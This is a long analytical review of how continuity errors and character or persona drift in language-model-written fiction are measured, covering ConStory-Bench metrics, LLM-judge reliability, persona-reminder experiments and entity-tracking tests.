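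Averaging the stories' error densities gives a different result from dividing all the errors by all the words. Li and colleagues give an example with five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, which contain 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 errors. The densities are 2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0 errors per 10,000 words, which average 1.43. Li and colleagues, however, divide the six errors by the total of 32,800 words and get 1.83.

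The choice between pooling errors across stories and averaging each story's error density matters most for models that write very short stories. LongAlign-13B, an older model, averaged 0.20 errors and 1,624 words per story, or 1.23 errors per 10,000 words when pooled. Its published density is 3.664, almost three times as high. Over 90% of its stories had fewer than 1,000 words, and one error in a 500-word story gives that story a density of 20.

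### Group Relative Rank

Density cannot separate an error-free story of 800 words from an error-free story of 8,000, although the prompts in ConStory-Bench ask for at least 8,000. Some prompts are also harder than others. Li and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Group Relative Rank (GRR), which compares models on the same prompt. Each story gets a score

$$Q_{m,i}=\frac{w_{m,i}}{1+e_{m,i}}$$

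and the models are ranked by it, with the highest score first. A model's GRR is its average rank over all the prompts it completed, so lower is better.

Suppose three models respond to one prompt:

| Model | Words | Errors | Error density | $Q$ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 2 | 2.22 | 3,000 | 2 |
| B | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 3 |
| C | 8,000 | 1 | 1.25 | 4,000 | 1 |

If model C comes first here, third on the next prompt and second on another, its GRR is 2.

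Model B ranks last even though it has no errors. GRR rewards length so strongly that it is better understood as measuring how much a model writes per error than how consistent it is. In the published results, LongWriter-Zero and Grok-4 have almost the same density, 0.669 and 0.670. But LongWriter-Zero, which wrote about 13,400 words per story, has an average rank of 5.45, while Grok-4, which wrote about 2,800, has an average rank of 13.38. Ranks also depend on which other models were tested, so GRR values from different studies can't be compared.

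### Counting contradictions or kinds of contradiction

Both formulas use an error count, which can be obtained in more than one way. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, adapted ConStory-Bench to stories of up to 100,000 words to test NstAgent, their own writing system. They report that the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many of the 19 subtypes have at least one contradiction. They publish that figure as *subtype* density and add an *instance* density, which counts every reported contradiction.

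If a story changes three characters' eye colour and a fourth character's name, it has four instances but only two subtypes, appearance mismatches and nomenclature confusions. Counting subtypes prevents one kind of mistake from dominating the total. It also limits the count to 19, however long the story is.

Neither instance density nor subtype density reliably counts an error once. Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories and found that their judge assigned each one to about four subtypes on average. They take this as a reason to prefer subtype density, which cannot exceed instance density. But an error assigned to four subtypes adds four to both counts, because counting subtypes removes only repeats within the same subtype.

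### When the story is a novel

Dividing contradiction counts by length makes stories comparable only if the judge finds the same share of contradictions in long texts as in short ones. Wan and Chen tested this on stories written from 20 prompts by an early version of NstAgent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An LLM judge read each story in full and listed its contradictions.

| Length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Instance density | Subtypes reported per story | Subtype density |
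|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

The novels are five times as long as the shorter stories, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions in them, or about half as many for the same length of text. Wan and Chen think this is because the judge didn't list every contradiction, rather than because the novels are more consistent.

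To solve this, they limit how much text the judge has to search for errors. They insert a marker between chapters, roughly 10,000 words before the end. The judge still reads the whole novel, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. For example, if the marker in a 40-chapter novel is before chapter 37, an error counts when a character has blue eyes in chapter 2 and green eyes in chapter 38. It doesn't count if her eyes turn green in chapter 20 and the last four chapters never mention them. Density is the number of reported errors divided by the number of words after the marker. Measured this way, instance density in stories by the finished version of NstAgent no longer falls steadily with length. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, it is 6.4 at 10,000 words and 7.2 at 100,000.

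The judge still has to connect a late passage with one that may be 90,000 words earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted pairs of plainly contradictory statements into stories of four lengths, with up to about 101,000 words between the two statements. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category, and distance made no difference. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge's recall fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

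The inserted statements were explicit and easy to notice, as Wan and Chen acknowledge, so the judge's near-perfect score doesn't show that it would catch subtle contradictions. The judge also raised many false alarms. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, it reported a contradiction of the type they were testing for in a quarter of the pairs. It reported some kind of error in 79%, most often a shift in style caused by the inserted text.

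Judging only the ending also distorts the results. The last chapters have the most earlier text to conflict with, so a perfect judge would probably find more contradictions per word there than in the novel as a whole. In a 10,000-word story, the judge covers everything, including an opening that has nothing before it to contradict. Counting abandoned storylines adds another distortion, because the judge looks for them in the whole novel but the formula divides by the words in only the last few chapters. In NstAgent's stories, abandoned storylines rise from 5% of all reported errors at 10,000 words to 12% at 100,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, and from 15% to 26% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Wan and Chen therefore also publish results that exclude abandoned storylines.

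### Different judges, different numbers

Li and colleagues report densities from 0.113 to 3.664. For stories of about the same length, Wan and Chen report densities from about 6 to 17 when they count instances. Most of the difference must come from the judge and its instructions, rather than from models becoming worse at writing stories. Both studies tested DOME, a system that plans a story and stores its facts in a database as it writes. Li and colleagues found a density of 1.03 for DOME. In their later study, Wan and Chen found a subtype density, the closer match, of 6.9 or 9.6 depending on the model that did the writing. They had adapted DOME and ran it with newer models, so the systems were not identical, but it is hard to believe that newer models made it six to nine times as inconsistent.

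Small changes to the instructions can have a large effect on how many errors a judge finds. Wan and Chen had the same judge read 20 stories of about 10,000 words twice, with instructions to report only errors that came after a marker. In one run they placed the marker before the first chapter, and in the other they left it out, so the instructions referred to a marker that wasn't there. The run with the marker produced nearly three times as many reports. Wan and Chen checked the reports by hand and found that about the same share were correct in both runs. The run with the marker caught 91% of the real errors found in either run, while the run without it caught 38%.

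An error density is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same judge, instructions and counting method. Even then, the comparison may be unfair. Wan and Chen warn that judges can favour text from their own model family, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged stories by two models, one of which belongs to its family.

LLM judges have trouble with long texts in general. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' verdicts with those of human experts. When picking the better of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts 53% of the time and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, agreed 64% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Judging which piece is better is more a matter of opinion than checking the colour of Dorian's eyes, so these figures are weak evidence of how well LLM judges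 find contradictions.

Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge long chains of reasoning that end in a right or wrong answer. It judged 60% of them correctly by itself and 89% when given reference material, such as the correct answer. A judge looking for contradictions in a new story has no such reference, so it must work out what is true in the story from the same text that may contain the errors.

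## What studies find in generated stories

Most of the evidence on contradictions in machine-written fiction comes from ConStory-Bench. To build it, Li and colleagues took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini turn them into 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One is about a dog with chronic pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps, and another is about a pizza-shop manager in Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late delivery. Just over a third of the prompts give the model only a minimal premise. The others supply an opening, a plot outline, or a beginning and an ending.

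### Scores on ConStory-Bench

| System | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| Grok-4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

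GPT-5-Reasoning had the lowest rate, about one reported error for every eleven stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 models averaged about 0.3 reported errors per story, and four models with freely available weights came within 0.03 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 0.37. Most stories had no reported errors. Claude's average, for example, means that at least 63% of its stories had none.

Many systems also wrote far less than the prompts asked for. Only four of the 21 systems in the main results averaged 8,000 words or more. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5-Reasoning, but its stories were about a seventh as long.

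In a larger set of 33 systems, 21 had their highest error density on the prompts that gave only a premise. Claude's error density was 0.670 on these prompts and 0.387 when it had an opening to continue. One possible reason is that models contradict details they invented more readily than facts the user supplied, but the prompts also come from different source stories, which could also explain the difference. GPT-5-Reasoning did worst when it had to connect a given beginning to a given ending.

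### Newer models

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with the same judge, o4-mini, but on only 20 prompts. Wan and Chen used 100 prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge stories that GPT-5 wrote in instalments with all the earlier text in its context. The table gives results for models writing without a special memory system.

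| Study | Writer | Judge | Stories | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 12,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | o4-mini | 20 | 0.08 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 12,000 words | GPT-5 | o4-mini | 20 | 0.20 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 12,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | o4-mini | 20 | 0.66 |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 0.20 |
| Wan and Chen, 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 5.43 |
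| Wan and Chen, 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 6.23 |

The Wan and Chen figures count subtypes. If every reported contradiction counts, they rise to 7.96 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash appears twice, with densities that differ by a factor of nine. The prompts explain part of the gap. Wan and Chen used only prompts with a minimal premise, and Li, Yang and colleagues found a density of 1.32 on their five prompts of that type. Most of the rest probably comes from the judge and its instructions, as with DOME. Even studies that share a judge can disagree widely. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's density is 27 times that of the older GPT-5.

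So we can't tell from these scores whether newer models are more consistent. GPT-5.4-nano's 0.08 is lower than every score in ConStory-Bench, but it represents two reported errors in 20 stories, and a third error would have raised the score by half. Human readers also checked a small sample of the GPT-5 stories in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* and found an error density of 0.096, about half the judge's figure. The readers may have missed errors, or the judge may have reported some that weren't there.

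### Which facts go wrong

Factual errors and errors of timeline and plot together make up between 65% and 92% of the total for every system in the main ConStory-Bench results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the density is 0.224 for factual errors, 0.128 for timeline and plot, 0.043 for world-building, 0.017 for characterization and 0.004 for style. (These add up to 0.416, not the overall score of 0.520, apparently because Li and colleagues pooled all the stories to get the category figures but averaged the stories' densities to get the overall score.) The judge caught planted characterization errors about as often as planted factual ones, so a failure to detect them does not explain why the characterization figure is so low.

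The same two categories are the most common in Wan and Chen's results, together making up 65% of the contradictions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories and 71% in GPT-5.6 Luna's. Wan and Chen also published densities for all 19 subtypes, so the subtypes can be regrouped by what the writer failed to do, as in the earlier table.

| What the writer failed to do | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
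| Keep a fixed fact | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Keep time and distance consistent | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Track who knows what | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Update a changed fact | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fulfil a promise to the reader | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Not a state error | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Almost half the contradictions involve facts that should have stayed the same. The most common subtype for both models is the quantitative mismatch, such as an army whose size differs between chapters. Failures to update a fact, the type closest to state drift in an agent, account for only about one in eight contradictions.

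This is weak evidence against the idea that stories go wrong mainly because models fail to keep up with change. A quantitative mismatch can itself be a failure to update, for instance if a story still has six bandits after two of the six have died. Stories also state many more facts than they change, so a model could be more likely to get a changed fact wrong than a fixed one and still make most of its errors on fixed facts. Comparing the two error rates would require counting how many chances a story gives the model to get each kind of fact wrong.

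### Longer stories and whole novels

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. They report a correlation between length and errors of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A correlation of 1 would mean that errors rise with length in an exact straight line, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship. Correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek's errors increase faster.

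The figure of 0.973 probably describes averages for groups of stories of similar length, which Li and colleagues plot. Averaging hides most of the variation between stories. The figure can hardly describe individual stories, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 0.15 errors per story. Nearly all its stories therefore had no errors or one, and counts of zero and one can't lie close to a sloping line.

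Errors grow in proportion to a story's length, even though doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of statements that could conflict. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, errors would quadruple too. But a new sentence about a character's eyes has to agree only with the few earlier sentences about them, so the risk may grow more slowly than the number of pairs. The judge may also miss a larger share of the errors in longer stories.

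Li, Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the effect of length, giving each model the same 20 prompts at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Seven of the nine models had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. With so few stories, the differences for any one model could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that errors become more frequent per word over this range.

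If density stays constant, we can estimate the chance that a whole novel is free of contradictions. For errors that occur independently, with density $D$ and length $w$ in words,

$$P(\text{no errors})=e^{-D\,w/10{,}000}$$

At a density of 0.5 errors per 10,000 words, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, a story of 10,000 words has a 61% chance of being free of errors. A novel of 100,000 words would have five errors on average, and its chance of having none is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. At GPT-5-Reasoning's density of 0.113, the chance of an error-free novel is 32%. A model would need a density below 0.07 to have an even chance of writing one.

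These estimates are optimistic in one way, since the judge found only 55% of the errors planted to test it. They are pessimistic about how many novels have no errors if errors come in clusters. For example, if each confusion about a character's age produced five contradictions, novels could still average five errors with an average of only one confusion each, and 37% would have no errors. The calculation also extrapolates the ConStory-Bench results to stories ten times as long.

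### Comparison with human originals

Li and colleagues did not run their judge on published fiction, so the models' error densities have no human baseline. The closest comparison is from Ahuja and colleagues, who had models rewrite old tales and ran their Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on both versions. They report the share of stories with at least one detected error.

In one experiment, models summarised 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. The judge flagged 31% of the originals and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which did best. In the other experiment, models retold 207 short tales in a modern setting. The judge flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did best, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, which did worst.

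Some of the added errors are clearly real. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is asleep and then chasing the prince. The rewritten stories were short, so errors like this can occur even without a long text.

The increase is harder to interpret as a difference between people and machines, because no person summarised or retold the tales. Some of it may come from the task. Anyone who cuts a story to 1,000 words may drop the sentence that explains a later event, and talking animals that suit a fairy tale can look like errors in a modern retelling. The judge may also have missed more errors in the originals because these well-known tales were in its training data. A fairer test would compare the models' versions with human-written summaries and retellings.

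### Distance between a fact and its contradiction

Li and colleagues also recorded where in the story each fact and its contradiction appear.

| Error | Average distance, as a share of the story |
|---|---|
| Geographical contradictions | 31.0% |
| Absolute time contradictions | 29.7% |
| Memory contradictions | 25.4% |
| Quantitative mismatches | 23.8% |
| Core rules violations | 23.4% |
| Nomenclature confusions | 23.3% |
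| Perspective confusions | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, a contradiction about geography is on average about 2,800 words from the fact it contradicts, while a change from "I" to "he" is about 420 words from the text it conflicts with. Li and colleagues conclude that models need better long-range memory to avoid errors of time and place, and that local checks may be enough for errors of style.

But two points chosen at random in a story are, on average, a third of its length apart. The distances for geography and dates are close to that, so they don't show that models are especially likely to forget facts from far back. The differences between the types may reflect how often a story mentions each kind of fact. A story may give a city's location only twice, many pages apart, but nearly every sentence shows whether the narrator is "I" or "he", so a change of viewpoint will always conflict with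 something nearby. To find out whether distance causes errors, researchers would need to compare contradictory pairs of statements with pairs that are equally far apart and agree.

Li and colleagues also say that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Their averages give limited support, since only two of the seven types in the table fall in that range, absolute time (48.9%) and quantitative mismatches (40.6%). Even an average near the middle wouldn't show clustering, because errors spread evenly through a story would also average 50%.

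Results for individual models can be based on very few errors. GPT-5-Reasoning's violations of core rules are an average of 0.8% of the story's length away from the fact they contradict, but its error density for the whole world-building category is 0.003, or about five errors in 1,990 stories.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

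$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th candidate token. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. If "letter" and "keys" each have a probability of one half, it is 1 bit. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 2 bits.

Li and colleagues calculated the average entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each point in stories by two small Qwen models. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, which is 19% higher. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averages were 1.14 and 1.28 bits, a difference of 12%. The researchers write that a model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest that high entropy could trigger a check while the model writes the story.

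That conclusion goes too far, because many words are plausible wherever a passage states a name, a date or an eye colour, so these passages probably have high entropy even when they are correct. The story could first describe Dorian's eyes as blue, green or brown without contradicting anything. Whole stories also contain many predictable words, which lower their average entropy. Comparing the errors with correct statements of the same kind would show whether entropy adds any information about consistency.

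Even if it does, an alarm based on entropy could be nearly useless. Suppose a story has 300 sentences, one of them an error, and the alarm goes off for half of all errors and a fifth of correct sentences. It would then raise about 120 false alarms for every error it caught. Li and colleagues report only averages, which aren't enough to tell how a real alarm would perform.

Li, Yang and colleagues built a similar idea into ConWriter, a writing system that checks uncertain passages more thoroughly. When they removed this feature, error density in 20 stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.13 to 0.55. This is weak evidence that entropy itself helps, because the stories also became twice as long, and ConWriter uses word variety and punctuation instead of entropy when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

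High entropy also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. The model may have failed to find the earlier fact in its context, it may have found two conflicting facts, or the scene may allow many continuations. Errors can also have low entropy, as when a model confidently writes the wrong eye colour, perhaps because heroes in such stories usually have green eyes.

### Errors that occur together

Stories with more factual errors also tend to have more errors of most other kinds. Across all systems, Li and colleagues found that factual errors had correlations of 0.304 with characterization errors, 0.255 with world-building errors, and 0.176 with timeline and plot errors. Style errors were almost uncorrelated with the other types. Li and colleagues suggest that the types that occur together share a cause.

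The correlations are weak. Even in the strongest, one count accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. They could also arise without any shared cause inside the model. A longer story has more room for errors of every kind, and a weaker model makes more of them. The judge might also report a single mistake under two categories.

Low correlations don't rule out a shared cause either. When most stories have no errors, chance has a large effect on which ones have two. Style errors are especially rare in these results, and the judge found only 35% of the style errors planted to test it, so a real connection could easily go unnoticed.

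Li and colleagues note on their project page that the pattern also differs between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation between style and factual errors is 0.429, higher than any in the combined results. But Claude's style-error density of 0.004 amounts to only about seven errors in 1,998 stories, so one or two stories could have produced this correlation.

Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes only one thing in the story. For example, researchers could stop a model just before it describes Dorian's eyes as emerald, insert a reminder that they are blue, and measure how the probability of "emerald" changes. A sharp fall would suggest that the model had failed to use a fact already in its context. If "emerald" stayed likely, something else would be making it likely, such as how often the word appears in similar stories.

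## Character drift

Character drift is any unexplained change in a character's traits, knowledge, abilities or voice. It can make two sentences conflict, as when Dorian's eyes turn from blue to emerald. A character can also start to seem like someone else without any direct conflict, as when a ferryman who grunts at his passengers in chapter one is chatty and encouraging by chapter ten.

### Which changes are state errors

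| What changes | Example | Conflicts with the world state? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the character | Blue eyes become green | Yes |
| What the character knows | Paul asks for Ruth's address, although nobody told him that she has the coat | Yes |
| What the character can do | A woman who cannot swim crosses a river | Yes, unless she has learned |
| Personality or voice | The sullen ferryman becomes chatty | Usually not |

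Most personality traits only make some actions more likely. A sullen man can make a friendly remark, so the remark is not a continuity error under the formal definition. If he is friendly in fifty scenes, the description of him as sullen no longer fits, but no single scene is a mistake. A trait is easier to check when the story states it as a rule. If the story says that a ferryman has not spoken to a passenger in twenty years, a single "good morning" to a passenger in that time contradicts it.

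A character's voice is even less a part of the world state. Some features of speech, such as a stammer, are facts about the character, but a habit of speaking in short sentences may be only a pattern in how the author words the dialogue.

None of ConStory-Bench's characterization subtypes covers personality, so the low characterization scores are not evidence that personalities stay the same. One of Li and colleagues' example errors does involve personality. Sarah, a student known for being extremely shy, stands up in class and announces that she is the most amazing student there, which surprises her classmates. Their surprise suggests that the model had not lost track of Sarah's shyness, but the passage gives no reason for her behaviour.

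### Drift and character arcs

In a character arc, something in the story causes the change. Here are two versions of the same change:

*Ruth never argued with anyone. Then her landlord burned her brother's letters while she watched. The next time he came to the door, she told him to get out.*

*Ruth never argued with anyone. In the spring she painted the kitchen and took in a cat. When her landlord came to the door, she told him to get out.*

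One way to tell an arc from drift is to delete the middle sentence and see whether the ending becomes harder to explain. Without the burned letters, Ruth's outburst in the first version has no reason behind it, so that version is an arc. The second version is drift, because its ending is just as hard to explain with the kitchen and the cat as without them.

The test can fail in two ways. The story may reveal the cause later, for instance if the last chapter shows that Ruth had just learned of the landlord's frauds. A gradual change may also have dozens of small causes, none of which matters much alone. As with plot twists, a judge has to read the whole story before deciding.

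The same distinction applies to facts. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing system that stores facts about its characters as it writes. The entry for a character called Lucia records that she is withholding evidence, and it changes only after she reveals a letter.

### Measuring character consistency

To check a character's personality, a judge needs a description to compare it with. *CHIRON* (Gurung and Lapata, 2024) draws these descriptions from the stories themselves, as character sheets inspired by advice to professional writers. A language model answers questions about a character, and a second step removes false answers using automated reasoning and an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another.

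Gurung and Lapata tested the sheets on masked-character prediction, a task in which a program must identify a character whose name has been hidden in a passage. The sheets worked better than comparable summaries. This suggests that they capture what makes a character recognisable, but the task doesn't measure drift. Researchers could measure drift by comparing a sheet for the opening chapters with one for the ending, though they would still have to separate drift from character arcs.

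In most newer tests, the model first receives a persona, which is a set of instructions to play a certain character, and then holds a long conversation. Researchers either interview the model while it plays the character or have judges rate its ordinary replies, and the two methods can give different results.

### Persona drift in conversations

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. Five models played students with different levels of ADHD symptoms, which psychologists already measure with matching questionnaires for patients and observers. Each student talked with a friend about the school day for nine exchanges. After every three, the model filled in the patient questionnaire in character, and three judges who had not seen the persona filled in the observer version.

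For students with strong symptoms, the model's answers about itself changed by 0.1 points on a 36-point scale, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0. But when the friend's lines were fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the observers' ratings fell by only 0.1. Much of the drift may therefore come from a change of subject. As Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out, a student who has stopped talking about lessons has fewer chances to seem inattentive. The fixed questions could also have prompted the behaviour that the questionnaire measures.

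The amount of drift depends on the model. *Stable Personas* reports an earlier version of the experiment by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in which ratings for strong symptoms fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models also drift when they play fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. A judge scored each reply on the character's knowledge, style and staying in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and fell further when the user wanted practical help. No conversation filled more than about three quarters of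 the model's context window.

In this study, personas drifted even when the models were asked direct questions. Their answers about the character's background got worse, and their interview responses matched the character's personality less closely. Larger models drifted less, which may be one reason later studies with stronger models found that personas stayed stable in interviews.

The replies also became more like those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston, fell by 41% between the first round and the last. This may be because the persona loses influence as the conversation grows, leaving the model's default manner, or because training pulls the model towards that manner however well it can retrieve the persona.

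### Fading attention to the instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed the first explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and used short programs to check the replies. Within eight rounds, the copy being tested was following its own instructions less and had begun to follow its partner's.

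A simple calculation shows why attention might fade. If a model spread its attention evenly over all the text, a description of $P$ tokens would receive this share after $t$ more tokens:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 200-token description of the ferryman would get 20% of the attention after 800 more tokens. After 12,800 more tokens, or about 10,000 words of story, it would get 1.5%.

Real attention isn't even. In a smaller LLaMA model, Li, Liu and colleagues found instead that the share of attention going to the instructions stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. They infer that the decline comes from the other speaker's text. If so, it should have little effect on a story written in one response, but could have more on one written in instalments, with a user's requests in between. The measurement comes from a single attention unit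 in 12 conversations, and they acknowledge that it shows only that drift and fading attention occur together.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looked for the effect inside small models by placing the same text after two different prompts and measuring how far apart the model's vectors were. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text and $\alpha$ is between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. When Xiang artificially increased attention to the instructions, the models followed them better but also began to echo their wording. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than two declines that happen together.

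But in the main measurements, the text after the prompts came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to either prompt, whereas a story keeps showing its characters. Each time the ferryman grunts, the model gets a more recent example of how he behaves, so the original description matters less. This can also make drift worse, because his first chatty scene becomes an example too.

If fading attention is the cause, repeating the persona should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models playing students with ADHD, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over 28 turns without reminders, the observers' score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

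| Reminder | Slowed the decline by |
|---|---|
| "Remember your persona", in two sentences | 22–27% |
| The whole persona again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviour that had faded | 87% |

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. When Leins and colleagues repeated the whole persona at three fixed points, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the stretches with a repetition and fell by 5.2 over the others. The persona clearly has more effect when it is recent. This doesn't prove fading attention caused the decline, because a fresh instruction would strengthen the persona whatever had weakened it.

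The 87% is less impressive than it looks. The model that wrote the new instructions had access to the student's score on each questionnaire item, so it partly tailored them to the questionnaire.

### The default assistant manner

Developers train a model to play one character above all, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the vectors of three models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as itself. They then subtracted one average vector from the other:

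$$a=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The result, $a$, is a direction in the model's internal activity that Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. Shifting the activity along this axis changes how fully the model takes on a role. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they shifted its activity away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

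*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* relates persona drift to a tendency to settle into whichever character training has reinforced most, at least when no human is taking part. Lu and colleagues found that models can also drift away from that character. With no assigned role, their models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in emotional conversations, in discussions of AI consciousness, and when asked to write in a particular voice. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close a model was to the assistant character, which suggests that drift depends more on the current subject than on the length of the conversation. That would also explain why a model playing a vampire can slip out of character when asked for a shortbread recipe.

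The default manner can affect what characters do as well as how they talk. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories and scripts a little over halfway through and had six models play the characters from there. In interviews during the story, the characters' answers about their knowledge, relationships and traits scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average, and the scores typically did not decline. The researchers then replayed 3,846 decisions with the personality removed, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories.

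The character Isolde is described as putting her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview. Yet she backed down at a point where her persona called for force, and so did the model when it ran without her personality. The model had Isolde's description and could report it accurately, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for her restraint.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are too cautious, but the models may be pulling characters towards the middle of the five-step scale used in the study. When a persona called for crossing a line, such as by threats or theft, the character did something milder 20% of the time. This was the top of the scale, so any departure had to be milder. At the bottom, characters who should have given way did something stronger 33% of the time. Mistakes by the judge could produce the same pattern. The stories did become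 flatter, however. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 originals, while only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved. A missing arc may be the more common fault in those continuations.

### What bears on state tracking

Unexplained changes to facts about a character, knowledge the character could not have, and fluctuating abilities can all be compared to the errors of agents that lose track of their environment. Knowledge errors are the closest match, because a writer has to update what each character knows after every scene, according to who was present. A character's temper needs no updating unless something happens to change it, and a model can describe that temper correctly while writing behaviour that doesn't fit it.

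Fading attention is the only proposed cause that could weaken both an early mention of the ferryman's brown eyes and the description of his temper. It could weaken an agent's instructions in the same way. But failing to use an old instruction is a different error from failing to work out what has changed since it was given.

A version of the reminder experiment with Dorian's eyes could separate these causes. Suppose a story contradicts its original description of the ferryman by giving him green eyes and a cheerful manner. If a reminder corrects both, fading attention may explain both. If a shift along the Assistant Axis makes him sullen again but leaves his eyes green, his cheerfulness has a separate cause.

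## How a language model keeps track of a described world

Researchers usually study state tracking in worlds much simpler than a story's. Some describe a few objects to the model, then a series of changes, and ask what is true at the end. Others examine what happens inside the model as it produces the answer.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built a test that many later studies have used. A short text gives the contents of seven boxes, and up to twelve operations then put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes. A much shortened example would be:

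*The peach is in Box 1 and the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the peach from Box 1 to Box 2. Box 1 contains the …*

Kim and Schuster designed their test because an earlier one was too easy. The earlier study used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to identify the contents of laboratory beakers. The probe was about 75% accurate, but most of the beakers were empty or had not changed since the start. Only 12% of the cases required the probe to follow a change, and it got 3% of those right. Kim and Schuster therefore report separate results for boxes whose contents changed.

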